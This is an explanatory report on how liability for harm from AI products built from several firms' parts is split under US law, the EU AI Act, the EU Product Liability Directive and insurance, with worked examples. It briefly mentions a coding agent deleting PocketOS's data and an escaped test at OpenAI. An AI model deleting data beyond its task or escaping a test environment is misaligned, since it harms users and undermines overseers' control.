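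A California law known as AB 316 has ruled out a version of Air Canada's defence since 1 January 2026. A defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*). This covers model providers and deployers, and normally firms that build on someone else's model. The original bill, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), did not mention firms that modify AI.

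The law does not make any of these firms liable. A plaintiff still has to establish duty and causation, and defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable. They can also present evidence that other people or companies were at fault, which the original bill did not address. If the rental firms had sued in California over the PocketOS deletion, Anysphere could not have argued that its agent acted on its own, but it could still have blamed PocketOS for the exposed token and Railway for the instant deletion. The law might not have covered Railway, since it arguably neither developed, modified nor used the agent that called its interface.

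AB 316 bars firms from blaming the AI system but still allows them to blame each other, and it contains no guidance on how to divide the fault.

### Dividing the loss

Under comparative fault, a jury assigns each party a percentage of the blame, including the victim, whose damages are reduced by their own percentage. Some states bar victims from recovering anything if they were mostly at fault. States also differ on what happens when one defendant cannot pay. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect all that the defendants owe from any one of them, and the firm that pays can seek the others' shares from them.

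Suppose the furniture shop's agent gives a customer the wrong instructions for fixing a wardrobe to a wall, and the wardrobe falls on a visitor. The visitor's medical bills and lost wages come to $600,000, and the damages for pain and suffering are $400,000. A jury puts 50% of the fault on the shop, 30% on the orchestration vendor and 20% on the model provider. The orchestration vendor is insolvent and uninsured. In California, defendants are jointly and severally liable for the financial losses, but each is liable only for its own share of the pain and suffering damages. If the two solvent firms split any shortfall in proportion to their fault, the results are as follows.

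| Rule | Shop pays | Model provider pays | Visitor goes without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $500,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $714,000 | $286,000 | $0 |
| California's mixture | $629,000 | $251,000 | $120,000 |

Under several liability, the model provider owes $200,000 whether or not its partners have money or insurance, so it has no reason to care if they do. Joint and several liability makes it pay an insolvent partner's share, so it might insist that companies building on its model carry insurance. That seems the better incentive for a market full of small firms, but the rule can be harsh. If the shop went bankrupt too, the model provider would owe the entire $1 million for a fifth of the fault, and it might respond by refusing to deal with start-ups at all.

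### How much to expect from courts

Judges can deal with harms that no legislature anticipated. Lin applied a 1960s definition of "employer" to machine learning, and Conway applied a rule about component parts to a language model. Neither needed to know in advance which precautions a vendor should take, because firms can work that out themselves when damages match the harm, as in Shavell's model. Lawsuits also force companies to disclose how their products fit together, which outsiders may have no other way to learn.

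But the process is slow. By the hearing in March 2027, Mobley's case will be about four years old, and nobody will have decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. The plaintiffs' lawyers may be responsible for some of that time. Lin accused them of unreasonable delays, which they disputed (Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers in Workday AI Bias Suit Defend Delays, Seek Co-Counsel* (2026)). A vendor may have replaced its product several times by the time a court rules on the original version.

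Settlements then stop the law from developing. Defendants have no automatic right to an immediate appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, according to FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, and after the settlement an appeal court is unlikely to review Conway's reasoning. Other judges can borrow it but do not have to follow it. The settlement may still have deterred Google, and the risk of a long public trial may worry other vendors even without a precedent.

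Many victims will never sue. Rejected applicants often do not know that an employer used AI, according to experts cited in CNA's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI bias in job screening tools*. Those who do know may find suing too expensive, and the plaintiffs in Mobley told the court that individual lawsuits would be unrealistic (Hoff (2026), in *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). If Lin breaks up the group of 15,000, its members could still sue individually, but few probably will. Arbitration clauses could likewise force Mercor's contractors to bring their claims one by one. Vendors therefore face much more pressure from courts when a failure gravely injures one person than when it does a little harm to each of thousands.

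### Colorado's new law and a federal bill

On 14 May 2026 Colorado's governor signed SB 189, which replaces the state's 2024 AI Act (Ogletree Deakins). The law takes effect in January 2027 and covers discrimination in important decisions such as hiring and lending. Developers and deployers are each liable in proportion to their fault, and a developer is not liable when a deployer uses its system in ways the developer did not intend or advertise (Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*). The law voids contract terms that make one party cover the other's liability for the other's own discrimination, so a vendor could not use an indemnity to shift that liability to its customers, even those with little bargaining power.

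Lawyers already disagree about whether a victim can recover an insolvent firm's share of the damages from the other firms. Holland & Knight (2026) reads Colorado's AI law as not creating joint and several liability, while McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* describes the law as prohibiting it. A prohibition would leave the victim to bear the insolvent firm's share, but if the law merely doesn't create joint and several liability, the victim might still establish it under other Colorado law.

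The AI LEAD Act, a bill in Congress, would settle whether AI is a product by making developers liable for defective designs and inadequate warnings. A deployer would count as a developer if it substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it, and contract terms that unreasonably limit liability would be unenforceable (Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*). A deployer could also ask a court to drop it from a case if the developer was available and solvent (Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*). This would be almost the reverse of Moffatt, because the vendor would be liable first and the deployer would be the fallback. Senators introduced the bill in September 2025, and it was still in committee in June 2026 (PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*).

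## The EU AI Act: how duties are split between providers and deployers

The European Union's AI Act sets out in advance what each firm that makes or uses an AI system must do to prevent accidents, depending on the firm's role. US courts, by contrast, decide after an accident which firm should have prevented it. EU lawmakers adopted the Act in 2024 and amended it in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI.

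### Providers, deployers and high-risk systems

Under the Act, a provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its professional work. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, includes both definitions. A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, can competently do a wide range of tasks and be built into many different systems. "Provider" covers both the firm that provides such a model (the model provider) and the firm that builds a finished system on it (the system provider). A company that builds an AI system for its own use can be both system provider and deployer.

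Most of the duties on AI systems apply only to high-risk ones. These include systems that affect safety in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems for a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. Using a powerful model does not by itself make a system high-risk. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) gives the example of an agent that summarises documents, which may carry few duties until someone connects it to hiring records and asks it to rank applicants. The furniture shop's returns agent and the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's data would almost certainly not be high-risk.

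The Act also excludes research and testing before a product reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. It is hard to say whether this exclusion would cover an escaped test like OpenAI's if it happened in Europe.

The provider of a high-risk system has the longest list of duties. It has to assess and reduce the system's risks, test its accuracy and security, and document its design. activeMind.legal's *Article 16* also lists keeping any logs the provider controls, registering the system and correcting it if it doesn't meet the Act's requirements. Before selling the system, the provider has to show that it meets those requirements through a conformity assessment. For a hiring system, the provider carries out this assessment itself. Among the listed sensitive uses, only biometric systems may currently need an outside assessor.

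Under Article 26, a deployer must follow the provider's instructions, have people oversee the system, monitor how it performs and keep the logs for at least six months. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Deployers must also tell people when such a system plays a part in decisions about them (Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*), whereas rejected applicants in the US often never learn that one was used.

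Model providers owe information to any firm that intends to build their model into an AI system, whether or not that system is high-risk (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 53 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*), so the duty would apply even to the furniture shop's suppliers. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses a systemic risk (Steptoe's *Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI models*, 2024). The Act presumes a systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Providers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate them, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties don't require a model provider to test every product its customers build.

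### Article 25, paragraph by paragraph

The first paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 25* lists three situations in which a deployer, distributor or other firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The first is when the firm puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, although the firms involved can agree by contract that someone else keeps the duties. The second is when it makes a substantial modification, which is roughly a change that the original assessment did not plan for and that affects whether the system complies. The third is when it gives a system that was not high-risk a new purpose that makes it high-risk, as when an employer buys a general office assistant and tells it to rank job applicants.

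Under paragraph 2, the original provider stops being the provider of that particular system but must help the new provider. This help, which the Omnibus spelled out, includes handing over enough documentation to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. The original provider does not have to help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, which a vendor can do with one sentence in its terms of service. The employer with the office assistant would then have all of a provider's duties but no right to the vendor's help. This is somewhat fair, because the vendor may have designed and priced the assistant for drafting emails, and the employer ignored a clear warning.

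Paragraph 3 covers manufacturers. For example, a medical device maker becomes the provider of a high-risk AI system that serves as the device's safety component if the system carries the maker's name.

Paragraph 4 is the most relevant to composition failures. The provider of a high-risk system and any firm that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for it must specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and other help the supplier will give so that the provider can comply fully with the Act. The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements. Firms that offer tools to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose models.

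The agreement covers help with compliance, not money. Article 25 does not stop a supplier from capping its liability at a year's fees, as the AI vendors' standard terms do. Paragraph 5 protects trade secrets but mentions only paragraphs 2 and 3, not the supplier agreements in paragraph 4, where disputes over secrets seem most likely.

The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also added breaches of paragraphs 2 and 4 to the offences punishable by a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The new rule covers the obligations of "providers and operators", but the Act's definition of an operator does not include a firm that only supplies a tool. If a search company refuses to sign an agreement, the fine may apply only to the system provider that needed one.

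### When the duties apply

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that it did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* gives the original dates.

| Duties | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
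| Fines on model providers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems for listed uses such as hiring (including Articles 16, 25 and 26) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market get a further reprieve. If a provider launches a hiring agent before 2 December 2027, the provider can keep selling it, and private employers can keep using it, without the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The reprieve may be short for agents, because model providers regularly retire old models, and replacing the underlying model would probably count as a significant change. But it gives vendors a reason to launch early and put off redesigns, including ones that would make the product safer.

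### A hiring agent with three suppliers

Suppose an HR software company sells employers an agent that ranks job applicants. The agent uses a rented model, an open-source orchestration framework, and another firm's tool for searching applicants' published work. Once the high-risk rules apply, the duties would fall as follows.

| Firm | Role under the Act | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| HR software company | Provider of a high-risk system | Test and assess the whole agent, and tell employers how to use it and what its limits are |
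| Employer | Deployer | Follow the instructions, oversee the agent, and inform workers and applicants |
| Model provider | Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model, and give the help set out in a written agreement |
| Framework's maintainers | Supplier of a free, open-source tool | Nothing under Article 25(4) |
| Search company | Supplier of a tool | Give the help set out in a written agreement, if it signs one |

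Suppose the search tool returns articles about a different person with the same name as an applicant, and the agent ranks the applicant lower because of them. The search tool found pages that matched the name, and the model summarised them correctly. The HR software company should have found the problem by testing the agent with the real search tool and a few common names, which it can do without anyone's help. But the search company could change how it ranks results the day after the test, and the HR company might learn of the change only from complaints.

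Two arguments support the framework's exemption. The HR company can read the framework's code, which it cannot do with a rented model, and volunteers might stop publishing useful tools if every commercial user could demand paperwork. But reading the code would not have revealed the weaknesses in how BerriAI published LiteLLM. The exemption probably does not cover a company's paid, hosted version of its own free tool.

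### When two companies' agents meet

A recruitment agency might use its own agent to send candidates' profiles to the employer's hiring agent. The agency's agent marks candidates "eligible" if they have the right to work in the country. The hiring agent treats the word as meaning that they meet the job's minimum requirements, so it lets through unqualified people and rejects qualified ones who still need a visa. Reid and colleagues describe this kind of miscommunication. Each agent could still pass its own maker's tests.

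No provision in the Act clearly requires anyone to test the two agents together. The closest is the system provider's duty to manage the risks of normal use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which can include misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems. If the HR company advertises that its agent accepts profiles from agencies' software, exchanging profiles is normal use, and the company should look for misunderstandings like this one. But it could plausibly meet that duty by testing with a simulated agency agent, and it has no clear right to test the real one. Article 25(4) would help only if the agency's agent counted as a service the hiring agent uses rather than an outside system it interacts with.

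The agency's agent may also be high-risk if it chooses which candidates to put forward. Its provider would then have the same duty regarding the other agent. Even if both providers are careful, each could test against its own guess about the other's agent, and both could miss the mismatch.

The employer could also have a duty, since it decided to connect the agents. If the HR company did not plan for such a connection in its assessment, and the connection affects whether the hiring agent complies, the employer has arguably made a substantial modification and become the provider. The duty would then fall on the firm that knows both agents are involved, but an ordinary employer is probably the least able to run the test.

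Even these duties often don't apply to other uses. If a company's purchasing agent buys servers from a seller's agent, neither agent is likely to be high-risk. In that case, the Act's high-risk rules wouldn't require anyone to test the agents, either separately or together.

### Where information fails to flow

System providers need to know how their suppliers' parts behave. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) examines how Article 25(4) might get them that information. The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank, published the paper in June, just before the Omnibus became law. The paper uses simplified examples, so it shows where the rules could fail but not how often they will.

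A system provider may not know who all its suppliers are. If the HR company adapted a ready-made agent for hiring, the agent might contain several firms' models. The company cannot sign an agreement with a firm it cannot identify, and that firm may not know that its model is helping to choose employees. Agreements are even harder to arrange for tools that an agent calls while running, because the connection may not exist until the agent makes it. Online search is among the most common of these tools. Many web services are free to use but do not have an open-source licence, so the exemption does not clearly cover them.

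Access to records is another weak point. System providers must keep the logs they control, but the logs of a model they reach over the internet usually stay with the model provider. After a serious incident, the system provider must investigate and report to the authorities. Schnurr notes that the Act puts no equivalent duty on suppliers to cooperate, so their help depends on the written agreement. OpenAI and Hugging Face found the source of their breach by voluntarily comparing evidence, but a supplier that expects a lawsuit has less reason to do so.

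Schnurr's main proposal is to pass information along the chain of existing contracts. The HR company would ask the firm that sold it the agent, and that firm would ask its own suppliers. Article 25(4) duties would apply only to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system. Suppliers could refuse high-risk uses in their terms, unless their conduct showed they knew of and accepted such a use. They would only have to answer requests tied to a specific legal duty, and would owe more information the more their part affected the system's risks.

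This is more practical than expecting one company to negotiate with every firm in the chain, and it would spare a search company thousands of requests about products it has never heard of. But warnings can get lost at each extra link, and Article 25(4) largely leaves open what suppliers owe one another. Under the proposal, the search company in the hiring example would probably owe the HR company nothing, even though the HR company would be responsible for the effects of the search company's tool. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that gave the series support or input, and large technology companies would benefit from a narrow duty on suppliers. Schnurr's reasoning does not depend on their interests, but a small system provider might have made different recommendations.

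Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, an article in the law journal *SCRIPTed*, finds it unclear how detailed a model's documentation must be, or how open a model must be to qualify for lighter duties. Teichmann also worries that firms that fine-tune a model (train it further for a narrower purpose) may not know whether they have become its provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* partly answers this by stating that such firms become providers of a general-purpose model only in exceptional cases. They could still be the provider of a high-risk system built on the model.

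Teichmann recommends standard contract clauses that oblige model providers to warn customers about newly discovered risks and help fix them. Providers of systemic-risk models would also track major uses so that they could send warnings quickly, as carmakers do in a recall. This would address a weakness in documentation, which can soon be out of date because it describes the model as it was when the customer received it.

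### Fixed roles and real chains

Teichmann defends the Act's fixed roles with four principles. Duties should go to firms that control the relevant part of a system, can foresee the harm, benefit from the product and are able to act. A model provider is far better placed than its customers to stop a model from revealing personal data it was trained on. A hospital can foresee that its doctors might rely too heavily on a diagnostic tool, and can train them not to. If only providers had duties, deployers might use AI recklessly because someone else had certified it.

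Fixed roles also make one firm, the system provider, responsible for the whole system before anything goes wrong. In the first section's example, the three firms would skip the $60,000 joint test because buying it would leave them $10,000 worse off. If the product were a hiring agent that needed the test to comply, skipping it would break the law. A 1-in-1,000 chance of a €15 million fine costs €15,000 on average. If we treat euros and dollars as equal, that is more than the $10,000 loss, so the test becomes worth buying.

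The fine is a weaker threat to small firms because their maximum is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is lower. A start-up with €2 million in turnover risks at most €60,000, so the chance of a maximum fine would have to exceed one in six. A start-up may worry more about the authorities' power to order its product off the market.

Teichmann's principles can point to different firms. In the hiring example, the HR company can foresee discrimination and earns money from the agent, but the model provider controls the model and the search company controls the results. The HR company is legally responsible for the behavior of parts it can neither inspect nor change. It also has to negotiate for help, and Schnurr warns that differences in bargaining power may prevent the firms from reaching a good agreement. A small software company is unlikely to get special terms from one of the largest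 AI developers.

Supervision is also divided because different companies developed the model and the hiring agent. The Commission supervises the model through the AI Office, while a national authority supervises the agent. If one company had developed both, the AI Office would supervise both. The two authorities can cooperate, but a failure in how the parts interact may not look like a breach to either.

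The system provider still seems the right firm to hold responsible when one company has chosen the parts and can test them together before launch. The case for holding it responsible is much weaker when an agent finds new tools while it runs or deals with unrelated parties' agents, because nobody assembled the combination that fails. The Act calls for Commission guidelines on applying Articles 25 and 26. These guidelines could clarify what a system provider has to test in those situations, but they could not give it a right to test an unrelated party's agent. A rule that binds only one firm might also lead the others to invest less in safety, a possibility studied in economic models of safety investment.

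### Fines do not compensate victims

A fine under the Act does not go to the person harmed, as Teichmann notes. The AI Office's new fines on AI systems go into the EU's general budget. An applicant wrongly rejected by the hiring agent could complain to a market surveillance authority and obtain an explanation of the decision, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. The explanation might help in a lawsuit, but any claim for damages would have to rely on other laws, such as national discrimination law or, for some injuries and property damage, the EU's Product Liability Directive.

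A fine can still make a firm more careful, since it costs the same whoever receives the money. But a firm is fined for breaching a duty, not for causing harm. If the HR company did everything the Act required, it would owe no fine even if its agent had wrongly rejected a thousand people.

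## The EU Product Liability Directive: who compensates an injured person

The EU's product liability law can provide some of the compensation that the AI Act does not. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* replaces rules from 1985 and covers products that firms place on the EU market from 9 December 2026. Products that firms placed on the market earlier stay under the old rules, which do not mention software.

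A directive works through national laws, which all 27 member states must pass by the same date. Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had done so by August, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. Germany published its law on 27 October, and A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) describes the final changes. Reed Smith counted eleven other countries with drafts, some of which may since have passed, but found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had published no draft by 4 December, although its government still expected to meet the deadline. An injured person generally cannot rely on a directive against a private company, so the old national rules will mostly continue to apply in countries that are late.

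### Software, components and connected services

The Directive imposes strict liability, so the injured person has to prove the damage, a defect in the product and a causal link between them, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This test can come close to a test of carelessness, as can the US test for design defects.

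Software is a product under the Directive even when customers rent it over the internet, a point on which American judges still disagree. A component is anything, tangible or not, that someone builds into a product or connects to it. Components include "related services", which are digital services the product needs to perform one of its functions, such as live traffic data for a navigation system. A rented model that writes an app's answers seems to qualify as a component. But according to a study for the European Parliament, large language models might fall outside product liability law (Kroet (2025), in *Don't drop AI liability mechanism, lead lawmaker warns Commission*), and no court has yet applied the new text to one.

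Judges deciding whether a product is defective must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with it. This comes close to a rule on failures that arise when products are combined, since a firm that tested its AI agent only in isolation could not dismiss the effects of surrounding tools as someone else's responsibility. The recitals to *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, introductory paragraphs that explain its articles, add that a firm that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes.

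A manufacturer is liable for a defective component only if it integrated the component itself or agreed to the integration. Making a connection technically possible does not count as agreement. If an agent finds and calls a new tool while running, the agent's maker could deny responsibility for the tool. The victim would then have to argue that the agent itself was defective because it relied on the tool too readily.

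### Who counts as the manufacturer

The manufacturer is the firm that develops a product, has someone else develop it, or puts its own name on it. A shop that rents a finished agent under the vendor's brand would normally not be the manufacturer. A victim of a defective agent would therefore claim against the vendor, whereas Moffatt needed to sue only the deployer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. A distributor is liable only if the victim can't identify a responsible firm in the EU and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month.

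A firm also becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. As under the AI Act, a substantial modification is roughly one that the original maker did not plan for and that increases the risk. Training an AI system on a company's own data could qualify, according to Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI*. The firm can escape liability by proving that the defect was in a part its modification did not affect.

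The original maker remains liable for defects introduced by its own later updates, and for failing to supply an update needed for safety. A substantial modification in effect creates a new product, so it also brings an older app under the new rules. This gives vendors a reason to avoid major redesigns of apps they launched before 9 December. The AI Act's transition rules create a similar incentive.

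### An injury from a health app

Suppose a small company sells a health app built on a large provider's model. A woman who takes a blood thinner asks the app whether she can take ibuprofen for back pain. She entered her prescription when she signed up, but the app shortens long conversations before sending them to the model, and this time it cuts the prescription. The model replies that a few days of ibuprofen are safe for most adults, which is reasonable general advice but dangerous for someone on a blood thinner. She takes it and has a stomach bleed. Her treatment, lost earnings and pain come to €100,000, assuming her country's law compensates pain.

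The app company might first argue that advice is not a product, since the recitals exclude information, including the content of e-books and media files. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held, under the old rules, that a printed newspaper was not a defective product because one of its columns contained harmful health advice. The woman could reply that the newspaper only carried its columnist's words, whereas the app produced the advice by running, and went wrong because of how it handled her prescription. Her argument seems better because the recitals list AI systems as products and recognise that software can cause damage "through its execution", but a court will have to settle the point.

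She can sue the app company as the manufacturer of the whole product. She can also sue the model provider, but only if the model was itself defective and made the app defective. In this version, the model gave a sensible answer to the question it received. The provider also has a defence if the defect comes from the design of the product that contains its component. So for a composition failure in the strict sense, where every part works as described, the Directive makes the firm that combined the parts liable, but possibly not their suppliers. If that firm is insolvent, the victim may get nothing. The woman's best argument against the provider would be that it should have foreseen that health apps would lose track of prescriptions, and so should have trained the model to ask about other medicines first.

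### What she has to prove

The woman has the app's answer, her prescription and her hospital records, which should be enough to make her claim plausible. The court must then order the app company to disclose relevant evidence, such as a record of what it sent to the model, but only as much as is necessary and proportionate. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the app was defective.

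German courts can go further and order third parties, including suppliers, to disclose evidence, according to A&O Shearman, so the woman could ask for the model provider's logs without suing the provider. This partly fills the gap that Schnurr found in the AI Act, which does not require suppliers to cooperate with an investigation. But a third party can refuse to reveal trade secrets, and its refusal does not lead the court to presume a defect.

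Courts must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Once she establishes a defect, the court presumes causation if the damage is typical of that defect, as bleeding would be here. If the case is too complex for her to prove even after disclosure, she needs to show only that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. She does not have to explain how the model works. The defendants can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

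A line telling users to consult a doctor would not make a defective app safe. The app company can't reduce what it owes the injured user by blaming an outsider, such as a hacker who exploited a flaw in the app. The court can reduce her damages if she was at fault herself, for example because she ignored her doctor's warning about ibuprofen.

Firms can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, whatever the firm itself knew. A failure that an ordinary joint test would have revealed should therefore count as discoverable even if no firm ran the test. This gives firms a reason to run it. Finland's draft law omits this defence, while Germany keeps it (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product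 Liability Rules*).

### How the firms divide the bill

Now suppose the prescription did reach the model, but the model failed to account for it, and the app had no check for dangerous combinations of medicines. If a court finds both the model and the app defective, the two firms are jointly and severally liable, so the woman can collect the full €100,000 from either one. Neither a contract between the firms nor a cap in national law can limit what they owe her. The firm that pays can then seek a contribution from the other, a right called recourse, but the Directive leaves each firm's share to national law.

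Contracts between the firms matter at this second stage. The table assumes that a court would assign 60% of the responsibility to the app company, that the woman collects from the app company if it can pay, and that the contract is enforceable under national law. The €24,000 cap equals a year's fees.

| Situation | App company bears | Model provider bears |
|---|---|---|
| Contract does not address recourse | €60,000 | €40,000 |
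| Contract caps the provider's liability at €24,000 | €76,000 | €24,000 |
| App company has promised to indemnify the provider | €100,000 | €0 |
| App company is insolvent | €0 | €100,000 |

The woman receives the same amount in every row. But the provider's incentive to make its model safer ranges from nothing to the whole loss, depending mainly on the contract and on how much money the app company has.

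A firm that builds a small company's software into its own product can agree in advance not to recover from that company any compensation it has paid to a victim. The software maker must have fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or total assets, counting any linked companies. Many orchestration start-ups would qualify, but a large model provider would not. A start-up covered by such a waiver remains fully liable to the victim, who may sue it directly. The waiver makes it easier for start-ups to find customers and gives those customers more reason to test what they buy, but it also removes part of the start-up's reason to be careful.

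The rule may change little in practice. Freeman and colleagues report that Germany left it out of its draft because existing contract law made it unnecessary, and the Bundestag did not add it later.

### What the Directive leaves out

Only natural persons, not companies, can claim for their own losses. They can claim for death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to property, unless they use it only for work. They can also claim for destroyed or corrupted data, but only if they never use the data for work. If faulty software ruins a laptop that a freelancer uses both for work and at home, she can claim for the laptop but not for her client files. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) describes the rule as excluding only data used exclusively for work, but the directive's recitals also exclude data used partly for work. The owner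 of private data may also get no compensation if they have a free backup.

The Directive does not cover purely financial loss, breaches of privacy or discrimination by themselves. The woman can recover lost earnings because they result from her injury, but someone who turned down a good job on a chatbot's bad advice can't recover the pay they missed. Victims of these harms have to rely on contracts, data protection law, discrimination law or national rules on fault.

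The Directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a defect in a volunteer's library injures a user, the company that built the library into its product is liable, not the volunteer. A company can supply software commercially without charging for it, so BerriAI, which uses the free version of LiteLLM to attract paying customers, might not qualify for the exemption. The recitals give two clear examples of commercial supply, software exchanged for a price and software exchanged for personal data, but BerriAI's free library doesn't fit neatly into either.

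In a variation of the health-app example, the €100,000 loss falls on the woman's employer. She was the only engineer who could finish a contract, and the customer cancelled it while she was in hospital. The defect and the injury are the same, but the employer has no claim of its own under the Directive because it is a company and its loss is purely financial. If it paid her wages while she was ill, national law might let it take over her claim for that money, but not for the lost contract.

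The three incidents of 2026 would also have produced few claims, even if the new EU rules had applied. PocketOS and Hugging Face are companies, as presumably are most of the car-rental firms, and companies cannot claim under the directive. The drivers collecting their cars lost time and perhaps money, but suffered no harm to their health or property. Mercor's contractors had their data leaked, which the recitals distinguish from having it destroyed, so they would have had to claim under data protection law instead.

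### The AI Liability Directive that the EU withdrew

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for people suing over AI under national rules that require proof of fault. It would have applied to "non-contractual fault-based civil law claims" for damage caused by AI, according to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496*. It could therefore have helped people sue deployers as well as vendors, and claim for losses that the Product Liability Directive leaves out if national law compensated those losses.

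The proposal would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems, even before the victim had sued. It would also have let courts presume that a defendant's fault caused what the AI system did, but victims would still have had to prove the fault. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if causation was excessively difficult to prove.

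The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw its proposed AI liability rules because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". Governments had shown little interest, and some questioned whether the EU needed the rules once product liability covered software (Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*). The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, argued that countries would have applied them differently. The Commission approved the withdrawal that July, and its *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025) made it official in October.

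The announcement came just after US Vice President JD Vance criticised EU regulation of AI at a summit in Paris. Tiemo Wölken, a member of the European Parliament, sued the Commission for documents that might show whether the two were connected (Kroet (2025), in *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*). The timing is weak evidence of a connection, because the proposal was already in trouble.

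Parliament was divided over the withdrawal of the proposed AI Liability Directive. Axel Voss, its lead negotiator on the proposal, called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake" that would leave AI companies facing 27 different legal systems. Parliament's consumer protection committee considered the law premature and unnecessary, and wanted Parliament to reject it (European Parliament's *AI liability directive*). The technology industry argued that the new product liability rules already dealt with the problem. Consumer and digital rights groups, including Mozilla, disagreed and used BEUC's *Open Letter to the European Commission on the announced withdrawal* (2025) to ask for new legislation.

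The industry's argument works for the woman with the stomach bleed but not for victims of discrimination or purely financial loss. Voss's argument also has a weakness. The proposal would have kept national definitions of fault and damage, so companies would still have needed lawyers in each country. Cristina Frattone makes this point in *Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) and concludes that the withdrawal hurts victims more than businesses.

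How much injured people lose without the proposal depends on the case. The rental firms that relied on PocketOS would have gained little from it, because a coding agent is probably not high-risk and they would still have needed a national law that compensates purely financial loss. French law compensates such loss far more readily than German law. An applicant whom a hiring agent wrongly rejected would have gained more, since hiring is a high-risk use and the evidence is in the vendor's records. But Frattone notes that the proposal excluded damage caused by a human assessment when the AI system had only made a recommendation, so an employer could have argued that one of its managers made the final decision.

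## Insurance: which AI losses insurers price and which they exclude

A company can often pay an insurer to take on losses that contracts and the law leave it with. Insurance spreads the cost, and it can also make the company more or less careful, depending on how the insurer sets the premium.

### How a premium can reward care or weaken it

Suppose the furniture shop's agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 million loss, and a safeguard costing $3,000 a year would halve that chance. The safeguard would cut the expected loss from $10,000 to $5,000 a year, so an uninsured shop would buy it. An insured shop might bear only the first $50,000 of a loss. If the insurer charged the same premium either way, the safeguard would save this shop just $250 a year, and the shop wouldn't buy it. But if the insurer checked for the safeguard and took $4,750 off the premium, which is what it would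 expect to save in claims, the shop would buy it.

Economists call the drop in care moral hazard. A flat premium also attracts the customers with the riskiest systems, a problem known as adverse selection. Both arise because the insurer knows less about the system than the customer does.

Insurers have solved this problem before. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and American states and cities still adopt its model codes, according to Gregory Allen's CSIS paper *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. In *Guardrails and Growth*, Kalinich (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee on behalf of the broker Aon that insurance "imposes performance standards".

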